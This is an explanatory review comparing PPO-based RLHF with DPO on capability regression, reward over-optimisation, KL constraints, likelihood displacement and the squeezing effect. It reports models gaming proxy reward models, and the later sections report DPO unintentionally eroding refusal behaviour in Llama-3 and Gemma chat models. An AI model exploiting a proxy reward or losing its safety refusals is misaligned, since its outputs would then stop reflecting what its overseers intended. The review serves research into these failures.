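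Ivison and colleagues also found that the PPO models were far more likely than the DPO models to reason step by step on mathematics and logic problems, even when the prompt contained no examples of this. They suggest that this may explain the PPO models' better reasoning scores. If so, the two methods differ partly in how the models respond by default, and the DPO models may be as capable at arithmetic as the PPO models. However, the reasoning benchmarks included step-by-step worked examples, which should have narrowed the gap.

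### Preference data matter more than the algorithm

Ivison and colleagues also ran DPO alone on 14 datasets, counting two ways of scoring UltraFeedback separately. Coding scores ranged from 37.7 to 46.6, and half of the datasets left the model below its starting score of 45.1. This 8.9-point range is three times the average coding gap between PPO and DPO. MMLU scores varied less, from 54.7 to 55.7.

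The content of the data explains only some of this. PRM800k, which pairs correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, raised the reasoning score by 1.9 points and gave the best coding score. This fits the prediction that training on preferences about mathematics protects mathematics performance. But UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset, raised the reasoning score more, by 3.1 points.

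Other differences look more like noise. Training on Chatbot Arena votes from 2023 led to a coding score of 45.9, while training on votes from 2024 led to 37.7. The full Nectar dataset of 180,099 pairs lowered the coding score by 1.9 points, but the sample of 60,908 pairs lowered it by 6.1. A single run with Nectar is therefore weak evidence about either algorithm.

The overall comparison is less noisy, but the difference is small. PPO beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points across all six groups, which Ivison and colleagues found statistically significant. Their paper also reports two overall averages for PPO on UltraFeedback under the same setup, 62.2 and 61.7, which differ by nearly as much.

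### PPO's own losses

The largest drop in capability in the study came from PPO. Ivison and colleagues repeated the UltraFeedback comparison with Llama 3 8B, keeping the training settings they had found for the Llama 2 models.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 58.0 | 58.6 | 56.4 |
| DPO | 59.4 | 56.2 | 55.6 |
| PPO, 8B reward model | 59.5 | 57.0 | 55.9 |
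| PPO, 70B reward model | 58.5 | 60.8 | 55.0 |
| PPO, 70B reward model, more mathematics and coding prompts | 58.3 | 40.6 | 48.2 |

In the last row, the researchers added prompts about mathematics and code to improve performance in those subjects, but reasoning fell by 18 points. The Llama 2 model trained with the same prompts finished at 53.1 in reasoning and 48.4 in coding, above its SFT scores. The old settings may have suited Llama 3 badly. The reward model may also have contributed, since it was trained only on UltraFeedback. In separate runs, Ivison and colleagues found that weaker reward models had trouble with prompts unlike those they were trained on.

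PPO's good results also depended on the strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$. The researchers tried values from 0.01 to 0.05. With the 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as $\beta$ fell, so they settled on 0.05. With the 70-billion-parameter reward model, a weaker penalty worked, and they chose 0.0325. At the lowest value, the model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate was highest, but its GSM8K score had fallen significantly.

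The reward-maximisation argument predicts this pattern. GPT-4's preferences had shaped the reward model, and GPT-4 also judges AlpacaEval 2, so a weaker penalty improved the qualities the reward measured but worsened others. Ivison and colleagues call this an alignment tax that $\beta$ can partly control.

Longer training had a similar effect. When the researchers ran PPO for three passes over the prompts with the larger reward model, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept improving. IFEval peaked after half a pass and GSM8K after one, the length used in the main comparison. Both then declined, while MMLU barely changed. PPO therefore looks harmless in the first table partly because the researchers had found a penalty and a stopping point at which it was harmless.

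### A theorem about answers outside the data

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* gives a theoretical reason to expect worse results from DPO. Its central theorem is that the models PPO can reach, using a reward model that fits the preferences as well as possible, are only some of the models that minimise the DPO loss.

The first half follows from the derivation of DPO, in which the optimal model for the best-fitting reward also achieves the lowest possible DPO loss.

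For the second half, the paper gives an example with three possible answers and one recorded preference, for A over B.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| PPO's solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A possible DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

If the trained model gives A a probability of $a$ and B a probability of $b$, the DPO loss is $\ln\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big)$. The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive, so the model can minimise it while giving most of the probability to C, an answer that nobody judged. PPO's optimum gives C no probability, because it multiplies each reference probability by some factor, and C's reference probability is zero.

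The protection is weaker in practice, because a language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the reference model gives C a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest equally between A and B. The reward model has learned to score A at 1 and B at 0, but wrongly scores C at 2. The RLHF optimum then gives C a probability of 0.4% at $\beta = 1$ and 98% at $\beta = 0.1$. PPO avoids unfamiliar answers only if the penalty is strong enough to outweigh the reward model's mistakes. The theorem is also only about which solutions exist, and a real DPO run may never come near the bad ones.

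A toy experiment in the same paper suggests that DPO can at least shift probability in the wrong direction, towards answers the preference data doesn't cover. The researchers used small networks with eight prompts and eight possible answers, and preference data that covered only some of the answers. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered answer from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model also overrated uncovered answers, but PPO kept their probabilities low. PPO generates such answers during training, so the KL penalty applies to them directly.

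### Code generation, where tests supply the reward

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* reports its largest gaps between the methods in competitive programming. The researchers trained Code Llama, Meta's open model for code, on two collections of problems, APPS and CodeContests. In PPO training on APPS, a program received a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. APPS has no preference pairs, so they used iterative DPO, in which the model writes new programs and the test results determine which ones are preferred. For CodeContests they also ran standard DPO, on correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset.

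| Problems solved | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APPS introductory, 7B model | 30.0% | – | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| APPS introductory, 13B model | 33.7% | – | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| APPS introductory, 34B model | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, 34B model | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

After one pass of standard DPO on CodeContests, the model's score fell from 15.2% to zero, and it produced many meaningless fragments of code. This loss of capability happened even though the preference data were about the skill being tested, so a reward that leaves out the skill can't be the only cause of the drops in score under DPO.

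PPO did badly too until the researchers improved it. With their baseline settings, it cut the 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, far below iterative DPO's score. Normalising the advantages, which are PPO's estimates of how much better than expected each choice turned out, brought the score back to 38.1%, and larger batches raised it to 42.3%. A comparison using only the baseline settings would have made PPO look like the more damaging method.

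The last improvement, from 42.3% to 44.4%, came from letting the reference model slowly follow the model being trained. The penalty then no longer keeps the model close to its starting point, and moving further away can help when the reward directly measures the skill being tested.

### Matched comparisons from 2026

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), an EACL student workshop paper, trained the same LLaMA-7B SFT model with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on a mixture of general and safety preferences. It used no standard capability benchmarks. A larger Llama model compared most answers with a reference answer, and the score is the share judged at least as good.

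| Model | Factuality, AlpacaEval prompts | Factuality, harder instructions | Conciseness, AlpacaEval prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 62.0% | 75.8% | 53.4% |
| PPO | 58.9% | 74.5% | 58.4% |
| DPO | 63.4% | 82.7% | 31.7% |
| KTO | 65.8% | 83.9% | 37.8% |
| ORPO | 64.2% | 77.1% | 53.0% |

When trained on the same data, DPO scores higher than PPO on factuality. PPO's small drops below the SFT model could be due to chance, because the AI judge agreed with human annotators on factuality only 78% of the time. On reading tests such as SQuAD, however, DPO's longer answers could lower its scores.

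In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared five methods on subjects that the preference data did not cover. They too measured win rates and safety scores, not capability benchmarks, and they warn that results may differ for coding and reasoning. In one test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and then had it summarise news articles. An AI judge compared each summary with one written by a person.

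| Method | Win rate, Reddit posts | Win rate, news articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the direct methods specialise too much in the training subject, because DPO's win rate drops by 32 points from Reddit posts to news articles and GRPO's by only 4. But on news articles DPO, PPO and GRPO score within two points of one another, and all three are more than 20 points above the SFT model. DPO's drop is large because its win rate on Reddit posts was so high. The clearest regression from the SFT model is PPO's 15-point loss on the task it was trained for, which the researchers attribute partly to PPO's instability.

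DPO also had a bad result in the safety tests. After SFT on a stronger model's answers, the open model OLMo-3-7B gave safe replies to over 95% of harmful prompts. After DPO on preferences built from the same stronger model's answers, the rate was 63% for the harder category of prompts. KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%.

Two more studies did include capability benchmarks, but both used tasks with checkable answers instead of human preferences. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K problems. The reinforcement learning method was a form of GRPO with no KL penalty, and the DPO pairs came from the model's own answers. At 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 31.2% to 49.1% with DPO and to 58.0% with GRPO. The average over ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande was 59.3% before training, 59.2% after DPO and 59.5% after GRPO.

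Removing the penalty therefore caused no visible loss outside mathematics. The training was short and the learning rate low, so the model may not have changed enough for a penalty to matter. But the details of the reinforcement learning mattered a great deal. Another variant of GRPO in Li's study became numerically unstable and left the model solving 5% of GSM8K problems.

In *EHR-RobustGym*, Qiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained five models to answer questions from a hospital database. They ran DPO, PPO and GRPO for 250 updates each, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. On questions that had an answer in the records, both DPO and PPO lowered the success rates of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama model fell from 52.5% to about 25% with either method. With Qwen3-14B, PPO raised the success rate from 42.4% to 70.4%, while DPO barely changed it.

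Qiao and colleagues also tested general abilities on eight benchmarks. Four of the five models had a higher average after SFT and GRPO than before either stage. In the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, GSM8K accuracy fell from 78.9% to 33.7%. SFT, GRPO or both may have caused this drop, because the comparison covers the two stages together.

### What stays unequal when the data match

Even with the same pairs and starting model, two runs can differ in how far they move the model, and this is the most important difference for the reward-maximisation argument. Ivison and colleagues chose $\beta$ by results, settling on 0.01 for DPO and 0.05 for PPO. The two values aren't directly comparable, but 0.01 is very permissive for DPO. Reducing the loss on a pair to 0.05 then requires the log-probability gap between the two responses to shift by about 300 nats, ten times as much as at the usual 0.1. DPO may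 have lost more coding skill because it moved the model further. Janiak and colleagues held PPO's KL divergence below 6, because higher values made the model refuse harmless requests, and used a $\beta$ of 0.1 for DPO. A comparison at equal KL would be more informative than either study's.

PPO also used far more computing. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, a PPO run on UltraFeedback took three days and training its reward model took about ten hours, whereas DPO took nine hours. PPO spent most of its time generating new answers, which DPO does not use. PPO's advantage may come from these fresh, on-policy answers. When the researchers sped up training by generating answers in larger batches, some answers were slightly out of date by the time the model learned from them, and the overall score fell from 61.7 to 61.1.

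It is harder to tune the two methods equally well, because PPO has more settings and fails more badly when they are wrong. Ivison and colleagues searched for good settings for both methods in trial runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. For DPO they tried three values of $\beta$ and three learning rates. For PPO they varied the penalty, batch size, number of answers per prompt and length of training.

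The choice of benchmarks may also have hidden losses from both methods. Tulu 2 had its worst losses under DPO in languages other than English, and InstructGPT had its worst losses under PPO on translation tests and on reading tests scored by word overlap. The eleven benchmarks in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* include no tests of these kinds.

### Does RLHF regress more?

With matched human or AI preferences, well-tuned PPO generally lost less than DPO on standard capability benchmarks, and the programming results also favour PPO. PPO's large losses came from particular runs with poor settings or unfamiliar prompts. These runs show that reinforcement learning can do severe damage, but if it maximised reward "without limit", ordinary runs would show such damage too.

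These results are too weak to reverse the prediction and conclude that DPO inherently regresses more. The average coding gap is 2.9 points over five datasets, the runs differed in KL, compute and fresh data, and the MMLU scores are practically the same. The results give only partial support to Azar and colleagues' theory that one-sided labels leave DPO without a stopping point. DPO made three passes over pairs with a single label each, at a very low $\beta$, so it could easily have overshot on all five datasets. Yet coding scores fell with three of them and rose slightly with the other two, so the damage also depends on what the preferences are about.

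## Experiments that vary how far the model may move

In the matched comparisons, DPO and RLHF moved the model by different amounts, so those studies can't show whether distance from the reference model causes capability regression. Other experiments vary that distance by changing $\beta$ or training for longer. If too weak a constraint causes the regression, tightening it should reduce the regression. Most of these experiments measure how much a judge likes the answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about benchmark skills.

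### A reward model that stands in for people

Reward over-optimisation occurs when the reward a model is trained on keeps rising while the true quality of its answers falls. Detecting it with fresh human judgements throughout training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, optimised language models against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

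They optimised with PPO, using no KL penalty except in one set of runs, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, but it shifts the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$.

With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and the starting model has a reward of zero, these curves fit the results:

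$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ describe how quickly true reward grows at first and how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that growth. They differ between the two methods and between proxies. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed it up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The PPO formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

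Setting the slope of the PPO curve to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The reward is back where it started at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is 2.7 times the distance and 7.4 times the KL divergence. With the invented constants $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the curve looks like this:

| KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 1.23 |
| 36 | 0.62 |
| 54.6 | 0 |
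| 100 | −1.51 |

An over-optimised model can therefore still be better than the model it started from. Over-optimisation means getting worse than the best point of the run, whereas capability regression means getting worse than an earlier version of the model. In this example, training past 7.4 nats wastes effort, but the answers don't become worse than the original model's until about 55 nats. The gold reward also only summarises what people like, so a model could lose some arithmetic ability anywhere along the curve with little effect on the reward.

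Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the proxy will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Random errors in the proxy would not produce a fall. If the proxy's score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, half of every gain in the score would be real, so true reward would rise half as fast as the score and never fall.

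Larger proxy reward models and more preference data both raised the peak gold reward, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 paper found no explicit law for the amount of data. The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

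### What the KL penalty changed

In one set of PPO runs, Gao and colleagues added KL penalties of different strengths. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy's score but not the gold reward, which depended only on how far the model had moved. The penalised models stopped moving sooner. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

If this finding holds generally, a tighter constraint prevents over-optimisation only in the way that ending training early does, without steering the model towards safer changes.

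In the same study, PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimised. A change unrelated to the reward increases KL without affecting answer quality, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. When they plotted gold reward against the proxy's score, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak.

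### DPO and PPO at the same distance

The 2023 paper that introduced DPO compares the methods by reward and KL divergence. The researchers trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward, so they could measure exactly how much reward each method earned. Of the 22 runs, four used DPO with values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 5, four used PPO with target KL values from 3 to 12 nats, and the rest used simpler methods. The researchers recorded the average reward and the KL divergence every 100 steps.

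DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO used the classifier's own scores as its reward. Errors in a learned reward model therefore can't explain the gap. PPO was less efficient at optimising the objective the two methods share.

This is some of the best evidence for the original argument's conclusion. If moving a model destroys skills, and PPO has to move it further than DPO to earn the same reward, then PPO should destroy more of them. But the experiment measured only the skill of writing positive reviews, and Gao and colleagues' warning about KL applies here too. The programming experiments also showed that PPO depends heavily on its settings.

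The classifier also labelled the more positive continuation as the winner every time. In theory, $\beta$ stops constraining DPO when labels are this one-sided. The runs still achieved their high rewards at a low KL divergence, probably because they ended long before the theoretical limit.

### The same rise and fall without a reward model

Unlike the sentiment task, summarising Reddit posts has no perfect reward. On this task, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO over-optimises much as RLHF does. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a direct method whose loss stops widening the margin once it reaches a set size. They trained each combination of model size and method for one pass over the data at each of seven values of $\beta$, then had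 GPT-4 compare the summaries with those in the dataset.

For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. The runs with the loosest constraint did best after a quarter of the data, then got worse while their KL divergence kept growing. Over-optimisation can therefore happen without repeated passes over the same pairs. Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL, though a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. The close fit shows that the curves have a similar shape, but it is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

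Two of the results bear on Azar and colleagues' theory. IPO, which they designed to stop at a finite shift, reached lower KL divergences than DPO at the same $\beta$ and was less prone to over-optimisation, showing little or none with the largest model. But $\beta$ also clearly affected how far DPO moved the model, so the constraint still worked within one pass over the data, even if it would fail eventually.

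Smaller models fared worse. At the same $\beta$, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further than the others and began to over-optimise almost immediately. Gao and colleagues had found that, with PPO, model size made little difference to where the peak came.

Rafailov and colleagues measured how well an answer's length alone predicted the reward built into each trained model. Length explained more of that reward in small models, and in models of any size that had moved only a little. They hypothesise that a model with limited capacity, or limited room to move, learns the simplest feature in the preferences first. Tightening the constraint through $\beta$ may therefore change what a model learns as well as how much, and a preference for length is unhelpful on tests that penalise extra words. Adding a length penalty to the loss did not prevent the over-optimisation and may have made it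 worse.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so Rafailov and colleagues look for the cause in the loss, which can reach its minimum even when the model puts most of its probability on answers that nobody judged. The earlier examples of this had one-sided labels, but it can also happen with balanced ones. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and one judge prefers A to B while another prefers B to A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the trained model does too. The loss is therefore the same whether the trained model gives A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% or 5%, 5% and 90%.

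### Does DPO escape the reward model's errors?

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* reports that DPO beat PPO in 62% of comparisons and beat the starting model, Alpaca-7B, in 66%. The paper attributes DPO's lead over PPO to the fact that DPO has no reward model that could overrate unfamiliar answers.

DPO does avoid that particular error, but the comparison is a poor test of how much the error matters. The paper's standard version of PPO had no KL penalty, so the experiment compared a constrained method with an unconstrained one. The RLHF run therefore maximised reward without limit, as the original argument's fourth premise assumes, but most developers don't train that way.

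The paper's own method is also reinforcement learning with a reward model, and DPO won only 26% of comparisons against it. This suggests that using a reward model does not by itself cause the problem. The method adds a way to recognise unfamiliar answers, by also training the reward model to predict the next token in its own training data. When the language model picks a token to which this predictor gives almost no probability, training assigns the choice a very low value, whatever the reward model's score.

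Answers from one PPO run show why this helps. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold reward model on 76% of comparisons between answers made up only of familiar tokens, and on 58% when the answers contained unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar tokens became more common as PPO training went on.

The researchers then compared their method with PPO under KL penalties of various strengths. The penalised runs began to over-optimise at fairly short distances, while the new method kept improving at larger ones. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that movement itself causes harm. The model could move further safely when the reward model could score its new answers reliably. The researchers measured only answer quality, but the same could hold for benchmark skills if the reward model can detect them.

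In one further experiment, which used GPT-4o as the judge instead of a gold reward model, PPO without a penalty ended slightly below its starting point, Alpaca-7B. It won 51% of comparisons against Alpaca-7B halfway through training and 47% at the end. The paper's own method won 62% at the end.

### What the repairs suggest about the cause

Researchers have proposed many repairs for over-optimisation in DPO, and some of them double as tests of what goes wrong. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, blame the use of old answers. Early in training, when the shift $h$ between the chosen and rejected answers is small, the DPO loss for a pair is approximately

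$$0.693 - \frac{\beta h}{2} + \frac{\beta^2 h^2}{8}.$$

The second term rewards a larger shift, and the third discourages it. If the model in training had written both answers, the third term would on average pull it towards the reference model just as a KL penalty does. In standard DPO, the answers come from a fixed dataset, and the term resembles a KL penalty less as the model moves further from that dataset. In a toy problem with four possible answers, the term and a KL penalty pulled the model in nearly the same direction at high $\beta$, but could pull it in opposite directions at low $\beta$.

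The fix weights each pair by how likely the current model is to write its two answers, compared with the reference model. If both answers are now a tenth as likely as they were, the pair counts for a hundredth as much. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries with Llama-3.2-3B, using a gold reward model as the judge. At $\beta = 0.01$, ordinary DPO's score peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. The reweighted version settled at about 30 nats, and its score did not decline.

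This result could also arise because the reweighting gradually stops training. The dataset's answers become less likely under the model as training proceeds, so their weights shrink. Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping. However, at $\beta = 0.1$ the reweighted version moved further than ordinary DPO and scored higher, which early stopping alone wouldn't produce. The result therefore gives some support to the idea that DPO's constraint weakens because its data are offline.

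Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, question whether one value of $\beta$ can suit every preference pair. Their method adjusts $\beta$ for each pair by estimating whether a slightly higher or lower value would separate the two answers better. In practice, this raises $\beta$ for pairs the model ranks with low confidence and lowers it for pairs it already ranks with high confidence. Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 46.4% of length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 comparisons after this training and 40.3% after ordinary DPO. A uniformly tighter constraint would have produced a smaller gain, at least on chat benchmarks.

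### Beta, logic and arithmetic

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, measured skills directly while varying $\beta$. He trained three pretrained models (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B) with DPO at 13 values of $\beta$ from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run lasted 200 steps with four pairs per step. He then tested the models on 14 short probes of logic, arithmetic, output format, negation and resistance to false claims. A probe's score is the log-probability per token of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, so a positive score means the model gives the right answer a higher probability per token.

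The table shows part of the sweep for Mistral-7B. The last column divides the preference margin by $\beta$ to recover the shift in nats. This assumes that Pollanen's margin includes the factor $\beta$, as preference margins usually do.

| β | Logic | Arithmetic | Format | Negation | Preference margin | Implied shift (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | 2.81 | 4.44 | 4.25 | 1.4 | 2,800 |
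| 0.001 | −0.65 | 2.34 | −0.62 | 3.59 | 3.1 | 3,100 |
| 0.004 | −0.33 | 2.68 | −0.52 | 3.88 | 5.8 | 1,450 |
| 0.008 | 0.16 | 2.67 | −1.11 | 3.61 | 7.3 | 910 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 2.75 | −0.90 | 3.66 | 5.3 | 530 |
| 0.02 | −0.02 | 2.67 | −1.17 | 3.17 | 5.0 | 250 |
| 0.1 | −0.38 | 2.47 | −1.24 | 2.02 | 8.3 | 83 |

Pollanen treats a larger $\beta$ as more pressure on the model, but a larger $\beta$ is usually taken to limit how far the model moves. The implied shifts support the usual reading, since the model moved far less at $\beta = 0.1$ than at 0.0005. Varying $\beta$ also changes which pairs the model learns from. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) describes $\beta$ as the sharpness of the loss. When it is very large, the model learns only from pairs whose shift does not already go in the right direction.

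If movement alone lowered scores, they should improve down the table as the shift shrinks. Instead, arithmetic hardly changes over a 200-fold range of $\beta$, and format and negation get worse. But the sweep has no row for the untrained models, so it can't show which scores fell during training.

Mistral's average logic score is highest at intermediate values of $\beta$, and Pollanen emphasises the narrow band around $\beta = 0.01$ where it becomes positive. The average comes from only three probes. Mistral got one right at every $\beta$, another only at $\beta = 0.001$, and the third never. It therefore answered the most probes correctly at $\beta = 0.001$, where its average was lowest. The band also depends on chance. At $\beta = 0.006$, the logic scores of five runs that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of 0.13, not much less than the height of the peak.

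Pollanen found that across the 13 runs of LLaMA-2-7B, a higher preference margin went with a lower logic score (correlation −0.91). He concludes that developers who choose $\beta$ by the margin may pick a model that reasons worse. The warning is sensible, and Rafailov and colleagues found something similar for answer quality, where a DPO model's accuracy at ranking pairs had little or no relation to its win rate. But a correlation measures how consistent a relationship is, not how large, and Pollanen himself describes LLaMA's logic as frozen across the sweep. For Mistral, the correlation between margin and logic score was weak and positive (0.27).

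Pollanen also reports that damage persists after $\beta$ is lowered. Over five seeds, Mistral averaged 0.29 in logic after 200 steps at $\beta = 0.01$, and −0.12 after 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. But the second group trained for twice as long, and the experiment has no group with 400 steps at 0.01, so longer training could explain the whole difference.

On GSM8K, the only standard benchmark in the sweep, Mistral's accuracy peaked at $\beta = 0.02$, towards the tighter end of the range but not at the tightest setting. These models had no SFT, so DPO may have partly taught them how to answer at all, which too tight a constraint would prevent. With PPO, too weak a penalty also lowered GSM8K accuracy in Ivison and colleagues' runs, while even a very strong penalty did not fully restore InstructGPT's reading scores.

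## How DPO shifts probability and when that harms capabilities

DPO can make a model worse even without a reward model to exploit and with good chosen answers in its data. Both answers in a pair can become less likely as the loss falls, and the loss does not control which other answers gain that probability.

### The DPO gradient

With $h$ again standing for the shift in nats, the DPO loss for one pair is $-\ln\sigma(\beta h)$. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability, which is the direction in the space of weights that raises it fastest, and let $g_l$ be the same for the rejected answer. The gradient of the loss is then

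$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big(g_w - g_l\big).$$

Training moves the weights along $g_w - g_l$, towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The factor in front scales the update. At $\beta = 0.1$, it is 0.05 before training and about 0.005 once the shift reaches 30 nats. For a single pair, $\beta$ changes the size of each update but not its direction.

A small update changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

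$$\text{chosen: } \|g_w\|^2 - g_w\!\cdot g_l, \qquad \text{rejected: } g_w\!\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2.$$

The inner product $g_w\cdot g_l$ measures how much an update that raises one answer's probability also raises the other's. Subtracting the rejected answer's change in log-probability from the chosen answer's gives $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the gap widens and the loss falls. But the chosen answer loses probability whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. This happens only when the two gradients overlap strongly and the rejected answer's gradient is larger.

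### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named likelihood displacement and showed that it can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. They asked models whether they agreed with a statement and used DPO to train them to prefer one reply over another. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, while other tokens, including "Yes", became more likely.

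An invented example shows how this can happen. A language model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, its hidden embedding, and scores each token by the inner product of that list with the token's own list. Suppose each list has two numbers, and the first stands for denial. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (2, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). If DPO trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never" by adjusting only the hidden embedding, it moves the embedding along "No" minus "Never", which is (−1, −1). This lowers the embedding's denial number, which raises the score of "Yes".

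| Shift $h$ (nats) | "No" (chosen) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" | DPO loss, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 5% | 15% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 65% | 1.5% | 33% | 0.644 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.4% | 58% | 0.598 |
| 4 | 9% | 0.01% | 91% | 0.513 |

The loss falls at every step, although the model ends up giving the opposite of the answer it was supposed to learn.

Displacement can also be harmless. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the biggest gains went to the same word in lower case or with a space in front. When the preferred answer was "Sure" and the rejected one was "Yes", some of the probability went to "No" and "Never". They call displacement catastrophic when probability moves to answers much worse than the preferred one.

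For longer answers, they derived a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. If $H_w$ is the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over the tokens of the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w\!\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

This has the same form as the condition on gradients above, but uses hidden embeddings instead. To test it, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group. Training on higher-scoring pairs lowered the chosen answers' log-probability more, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

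In their most practical experiment, they trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own answers. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES prevented the drop.

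The experiment shows that DPO can reverse the behaviour it is meant to train, but that behaviour was refusal, which capability benchmarks don't measure. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved benchmark performance, which suggests that displacement is usually benign in general-purpose training.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain why much of the lost probability goes to the token that is already most probable. Pushing down one token lowers its score and raises every other token's score in proportion to how probable that other token currently is.

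Suppose the next token has four candidates, with probabilities of 80%, 15%, 4.9% and 0.1%. One large update that lowers the probability of the last candidate, the rejected token, changes these to 88.7%, 8.7%, 2.6% and 0.02%. The rejected token had only 0.1% to lose, so almost all of the first candidate's gain comes from the second and third candidates, even though neither was rejected. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They find it strongest when the rejected answer is already unlikely and the model is confident.

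If the chosen and rejected tokens are alternatives at the same position, the upward push on the chosen token cancels this side effect. But once the two answers diverge, their later tokens follow different text, so the push against the rejected answer squeezes probability with no upward push at the same position to cancel it.

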